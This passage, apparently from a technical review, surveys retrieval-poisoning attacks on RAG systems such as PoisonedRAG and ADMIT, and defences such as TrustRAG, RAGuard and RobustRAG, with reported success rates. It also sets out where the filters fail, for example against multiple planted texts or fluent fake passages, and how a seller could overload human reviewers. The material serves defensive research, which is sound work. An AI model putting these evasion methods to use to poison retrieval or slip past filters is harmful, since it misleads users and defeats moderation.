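When PoisonedRAG planted five texts per question, this defence caught 92% to 97% of them and wrongly flagged 2% to 10% of the genuine texts. (The paper calls the share of planted texts caught "detection accuracy".) The model then answered at least 97% of the questions correctly. Cheng and colleagues also tested an undefended system on three of the collections, and that system answered no questions correctly.

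These are strong results for a filter that needs no examples of known attacks. But Cheng and colleagues used only questions with short, definite answers, and accuracy fell once an attacker planted more than seven texts per question. Most questions had at most five relevant genuine texts in the corpus, so retrieving more texts could not dilute the false ones further.

The paper's description of the third step also seems incomplete. The paper sets the limit at the similarity that 97.5% of randomly chosen texts fall below. In a corpus of 2.7 million texts, about 67,000 would exceed that limit, almost certainly including all 15 that the search ranks highest. The filter would then discard everything, which contradicts the reported results. An operator would therefore have to find a workable limit by experiment.

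A similarity filter could defeat the purpose of retrieval in an example library. If a moderator stores one of the herbal seller's invented diaries and the seller then posts a slightly altered copy, the stored diary is the most useful example in the library, but the filter would probably remove it because it is also the entry most similar to the new advert.

### Groups of similar texts

An attacker who plants several false texts for the same item often generates them in the same way, so they tend to resemble one another. The first stage of TrustRAG, a system by Zhou and colleagues, looks for such groups. It converts the retrieved texts into embeddings and sorts them into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups texts whose embeddings are close together. TrustRAG then removes a cluster if it is suspiciously tight and its texts share much of their wording. The wording check is meant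 to save genuine texts that happen to share a cluster with a single planted one.

In the second stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining texts, discards conflicting or irrelevant material, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable. The next table shows results for Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, when PoisonedRAG planted one text per question. The figures in brackets show how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

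| Set-up | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, no attack | 57% correct | 70% correct | 70% correct |
| Ordinary retrieval, no attack | 78% correct | 69% correct | 82% correct |
| Ordinary retrieval, attack | 28% correct (68%) | 42% correct (51%) | 52% correct (43%) |
| First stage only, attack | 38% correct (54%) | 46% correct (40%) | 50% correct (44%) |
| Both stages, attack | 74% correct (13%) | 67% correct (11%) | 84% correct (12%) |

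Clustering helped little here, as Zhou and colleagues expected, because a single planted text has no similar texts to cluster with. The second stage provided most of the protection, and it relies on what the model learned in training. On Natural Questions, the fully defended system did slightly worse than the same model with retrieval switched off. The protection would probably be much weaker for the herbal tablet, because the model may have learned nothing about it.

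In these tests, TrustRAG did not affect Mistral Nemo's accuracy when there was no attack. However, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that TrustRAG stopped most attacks, but that accuracy in many settings fell well below that of an ordinary system under no attack, usually by more than 20%. According to its logs, the first stage often removed every retrieved text, even when all of them were genuine. Cheng and colleagues, who were promoting a rival system, also found that TrustRAG discarded 21% to 47% of genuine texts without an attack and 52% to 74% during one. TrustRAG may remove genuine texts because K-means always produces two clusters, even when nobody has planted a false text.

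A later system, *GuardRAG* (2026), also retrieves extra texts and removes suspicious clusters, but deletes duplicates first. It needs no additional calls to a language model, whereas TrustRAG's second stage needs several. According to the paper, however, the clustering may be too weak to detect when the search returns only a few planted texts, and genuine texts that agree closely can look like a coordinated attack. If several pharmacies repeat the same registration notice for an insulin pen, the filter might remove them all. It might also remove a whole family of correctly labelled diary adverts from an example library, because variants of one scam resemble one another.

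### Removing one text at a time

The second system called RAGuard has no connection with the first. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, look at what a text does to the answer instead of how it reads. Their filter first generates an answer from all the retrieved texts, then leaves out each text in turn and generates the answer again. Each text receives a score:

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+\lambda\,\max(0,\;H-H_{-i})$$

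Here s_i is the similarity between the original answer and the one without text i. H and H₋ᵢ measure the model's uncertainty with all the texts and without text i, and λ, set to 0.5, weights the two parts. A text scores highly if removing it changes the answer a lot or makes the model more certain. The filter discards the highest-scoring text before the final answer.

In tests on questions from Natural Questions, attacks succeeded 3% to 10% of the time against the undefended systems and never against those with the filter. The attack was much milder than PoisonedRAG, however, and Kumar and colleagues list a comparison with PoisonedRAG among their most urgent next steps. Each condition also had only 33 to 190 attackable questions, and even no successes in 100 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

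Kumar and colleagues say their system doesn't cover planted instructions, attempts to sway opinions on questions without a single right answer, floods of irrelevant text, hidden triggers, manipulated questions or attacks that exploit the internal workings of the models. They also call the filter "structurally blind" to several planted texts that make the same claim. If three fake trials all support the herbal tablet, removing any one leaves two, so the verdict stays the same and none of the three gets a high score. Removing suspicious texts repeatedly might help, but they have not yet published results for that.

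A genuine text can also score highly if it alone contains the deciding fact. Suppose the search returns four general articles about diabetes and one entry from the medicines register, which proves that an insulin pen is a registered medicine. Removing the register entry changes the verdict, so the filter may discard it. The same is true of any newly added example or exemption that corrects the classifier, so the filter may block the corrections that the platform adopted retrieval to make.

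Checking five texts takes six model calls instead of one, or six million a day for the imaginary platform. Running the calls in parallel reduces the delay more than the cost.

Kumar and colleagues' other defence, training the search model to rank false texts lower, takes less compute to use. It lowered the attack success rate from 10.1% to 7.2% when 10% of the documents were false, but raised it from 6.1% to 9.1% when 5% were false.

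### Filters that missed ADMIT

ADMIT's passages had to read like ordinary prose, which makes them a hard test for filters that look for odd wording. For each claim, Wu and colleagues mixed one planted passage with nine genuine ones and used perplexity to try to tell them apart. This check missed more than 80% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged over 60% of the genuine ones.

In one paper's test, a filter that flagged unnatural text had an AUROC of 0.23, where 0.5 would be chance, so planted passages usually looked more natural than genuine ones. An operator could flag the smoothest text instead, but that would also catch well-edited notices from a regulator, and an attacker could get past it by adding a few clumsy phrases. The exact figure is hard to interpret because the paper names the tokenizer but not the model that supplied the token probabilities.

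Word overlap didn't separate ADMIT passages from genuine ones either. TrustRAG's wording check relies on planted texts sharing more wording with one another than genuine texts do, but pairs of ADMIT passages overlapped only as much as pairs of genuine ones, or sometimes slightly more.

Wu and colleagues also tested FakeWatch, a fake-news classifier trained by other researchers, on 500 planted and 500 genuine passages from each dataset. It labelled nearly all the planted passages as real. These passages came in many styles, from invented press releases to imaginary scientific studies, so no single surface feature distinguished them from genuine ones.

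These failures don't rule out filtering in general. Wu and colleagues did not test either version of RAGuard, and Cheng and colleagues did not test their version on ADMIT, although they report that it withstood two attacks designed to evade it. But a filter that checks only a passage's style is unlikely to catch a false passage that reads like a normal news report.

### How many planted votes a lead can absorb

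A system can limit how much each text counts without identifying which ones are false. In the simplest case, the classifier finds the seven stored examples nearest to an item and gives it the majority label. Suppose that, for a new herbal advert, six of the seven are labelled "unsafe" and one "safe". The seller then plants a near-copy of his advert, labelled "safe", which takes one of the seven places.

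In the worst case, it displaces an "unsafe" example. The majority loses a vote and the other side gains one, so the count becomes 5 to 2. A second planted example makes it 4 to 3, still unsafe, and a third makes it 3 to 4, which lets the advert through. If the correct label has a votes, the wrong one has b, and the attacker plants m examples, the verdict is certain to survive only when

$$a-m>b+m,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m<\frac{a-b}{2}$$

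The outcome can be better than this. New entries push out the lowest-ranked examples, so if the single "safe" example ranked last, the first planted one would only replace it, and three planted examples would leave a 4 to 3 majority for "unsafe". A system that counts every example above a similarity threshold, however many there are, is also less affected. Each planted example then adds a vote without displacing one, so a 6 to 1 majority for "unsafe" survives four of them.

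The same arithmetic applies to a vote that somebody may already have tampered with. If the vote is 6 to 1 and the platform believes at most two of the seven examples could be false, a clean library would have given the same verdict by at least 4 to 3. The platform can therefore accept clear majorities and send close votes to a reviewer.

But the bound applies equally to genuine corrections. If a new scam resembles six old adverts labelled "safe" and one labelled "unsafe", a moderator may have to add three new examples before the verdict changes. The system can favour genuine examples over planted ones only by checking who adds the entries.

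The bound also assumes that each example contributes exactly one vote, which is not guaranteed when a model reads all the examples in a single prompt.

### Fixed places for safe and unsafe examples

Class-RAG puts all its retrieved examples in a single prompt, but it limits the damage from false ones by using two examples labelled safe and two labelled unsafe. If a seller plants many near-copies of his advert with the label "safe", they can fill only the two safe places, and the prompt still contains two unsafe examples.

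But those two unsafe examples may be much less relevant. The prompt could contain two near-copies of the advert, with convincing explanations of why they are safe, beside old adverts for cinnamon capsules and a slimming tea. An attacker who can also add entries to the unsafe library could replace even those with examples that make the advert look harmless by comparison. Class-RAG's test of swapping every label added no new entries, so it did not measure any of this.

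Quotas make a simple majority vote impossible, since the count is always 2 to 2. The decision then depends on similarity and content, which a planted near-copy exploits. Quotas also limit genuine corrections, because the third and fourth most relevant new examples of a scam never reach the prompt. A platform could use larger quotas, but prompts would be longer and have more room for planted text.

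### A guarantee for evidence read separately

Retrieved passages have no labels to count as votes, but a model can produce a vote from each passage by classifying the item with that passage alone. RobustRAG, a version of this method by Xiang and colleagues, divides the retrieved passages into groups, often of one passage each, gets a separate answer from each group, and combines the answers. A false passage can affect its own group's answer but not the other groups' answers.

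For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote among the answers. Free-text answers are harder to combine because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" would count as different votes. For these, RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer, keep those that appear in enough of them, and have the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. It counts each keyword only once per answer, so an attacker can't gain votes by repeating a word.

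Xiang and colleagues then calculated what the worst possible attack could achieve. If an attacker can plant k′ of the k retrieved passages, the k − k′ highest-ranked genuine ones remain. A question counts as certified if the correct answer leads among these by more than k′ votes, because no false text can then overturn it, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

When one of ten passages was planted, the certified share of 100 multiple-choice questions was 71% for a Mistral model and 69% for Llama 2. These figures are the most relevant to a fact-checker, because a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" resembles a multiple-choice answer. For short free-text answers, the certified share was only 26% to 38%.

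The defence hardly reduced ordinary accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 answered 78% of them correctly with it and 79% without it. Reading passages separately took 1.6 times as long on these questions and up to 3.7 times as long on other tasks. The increase was far less than tenfold because each prompt was much shorter.

The percentages describe a test set and don't certify individual adverts. Calculating them required the correct answers and passages known to be genuine, and a platform has neither for a new advert. The guarantee also weakens as an attacker plants more passages, and it disappears when five of ten are false. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a human couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone unless the useful genuine ones outnumbered the false ones. A genuine passage that is on the right subject but doesn't settle the question doesn't count towards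 that majority.

Reading passages separately can also split up evidence that makes sense only in combination. In the Sean Connery example that He and colleagues used, one passage may trace the claim to a website and another may explain that the website publishes satire. Neither passage refutes the claim alone. A ban and its exemption can be separated in the same way. Putting more passages in each group reduces this problem, but it leaves fewer votes, so each planted passage affects a larger share of the vote.

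### When voting helped the attacker

Wu and colleagues tested several ways of combining evidence against ADMIT. In the first, the model judged the claim separately with each passage, and the majority verdict decided. In the second, an algorithm sorted the passages into three groups by similarity, and each group had one vote. The third added a passage the model wrote from its own knowledge, grouped all the passages, and chose the group with the highest confidence score. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

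| Dataset | No defence | One vote per passage | One vote per group | Most confident group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 63% | 93% | 54% | 33% |
| HealthVer | 59% | 78% | 43% | 47% |
| SciFact | 82% | 98% | 52% | 62% |
| Climate-FEVER | 67% | 87% | 48% | 43% |

Voting by passage made the attack more successful on all four datasets. The paper doesn't explain why, but the attacker may have controlled half of the votes. The attack's success rates without a defence match those for GPT-4o with five planted passages among ten, so this test probably used the same setting. RobustRAG's guarantee would not apply in that setting.

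Each planted passage had to be persuasive beside contrary evidence, so it would almost always be persuasive alone. All five genuine passages must therefore refute the false claim just to tie the vote, but many genuine passages discuss the same subject without refuting the claim. If each one refutes it 60% of the time, independently of the others, all five do so only 8% of the time, and the attacker wins the other 92%. That is close to the result for FEVER, but the paper doesn't report the individual votes, so it doesn't show whether undecided genuine passages were the cause.

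A single decisive refutation can outweigh several false passages when the model reads them all together, but not in a simple vote. Voting should do better against one planted passage among ten, a case Wu and colleagues did not test. Two decisive genuine passages would then outvote the planted one, if the system ignored undecided passages instead of counting them as votes for "not enough information".

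Grouping worked better, perhaps because similar planted passages ended up in the same group and shared one vote. It lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 30 percentage points and needs only three verdicts per claim. The version that included the model's own knowledge helped most on FEVER, which covers general knowledge, and less on health and scientific claims. Even in the best result, a third of the attacks succeeded. Genuine passages that agree closely would also share a single vote.

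Searching repeatedly gave no protection. Wu and colleagues attacked ReAct agents, in which a language model alternates between reasoning and searching until it reaches a verdict. The agents retrieved at least 99% of the planted text, even though they rephrase their searches as they go and could have missed it. The attack succeeded 37% to 65% of the time with one planted passage per claim and 88% to 94% with five. Both ranges are higher than for GPT-4o reading ten passages at once, though the set-ups differ.

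The agents tended to give a definite verdict even when the evidence conflicted, instead of returning "not enough information". An operator could tell an agent to refer such cases to a reviewer. But the imaginary platform's reviewers can check only 0.6% of its adverts, and a seller could use up some of that capacity by planting just enough false evidence to make many adverts look disputed.
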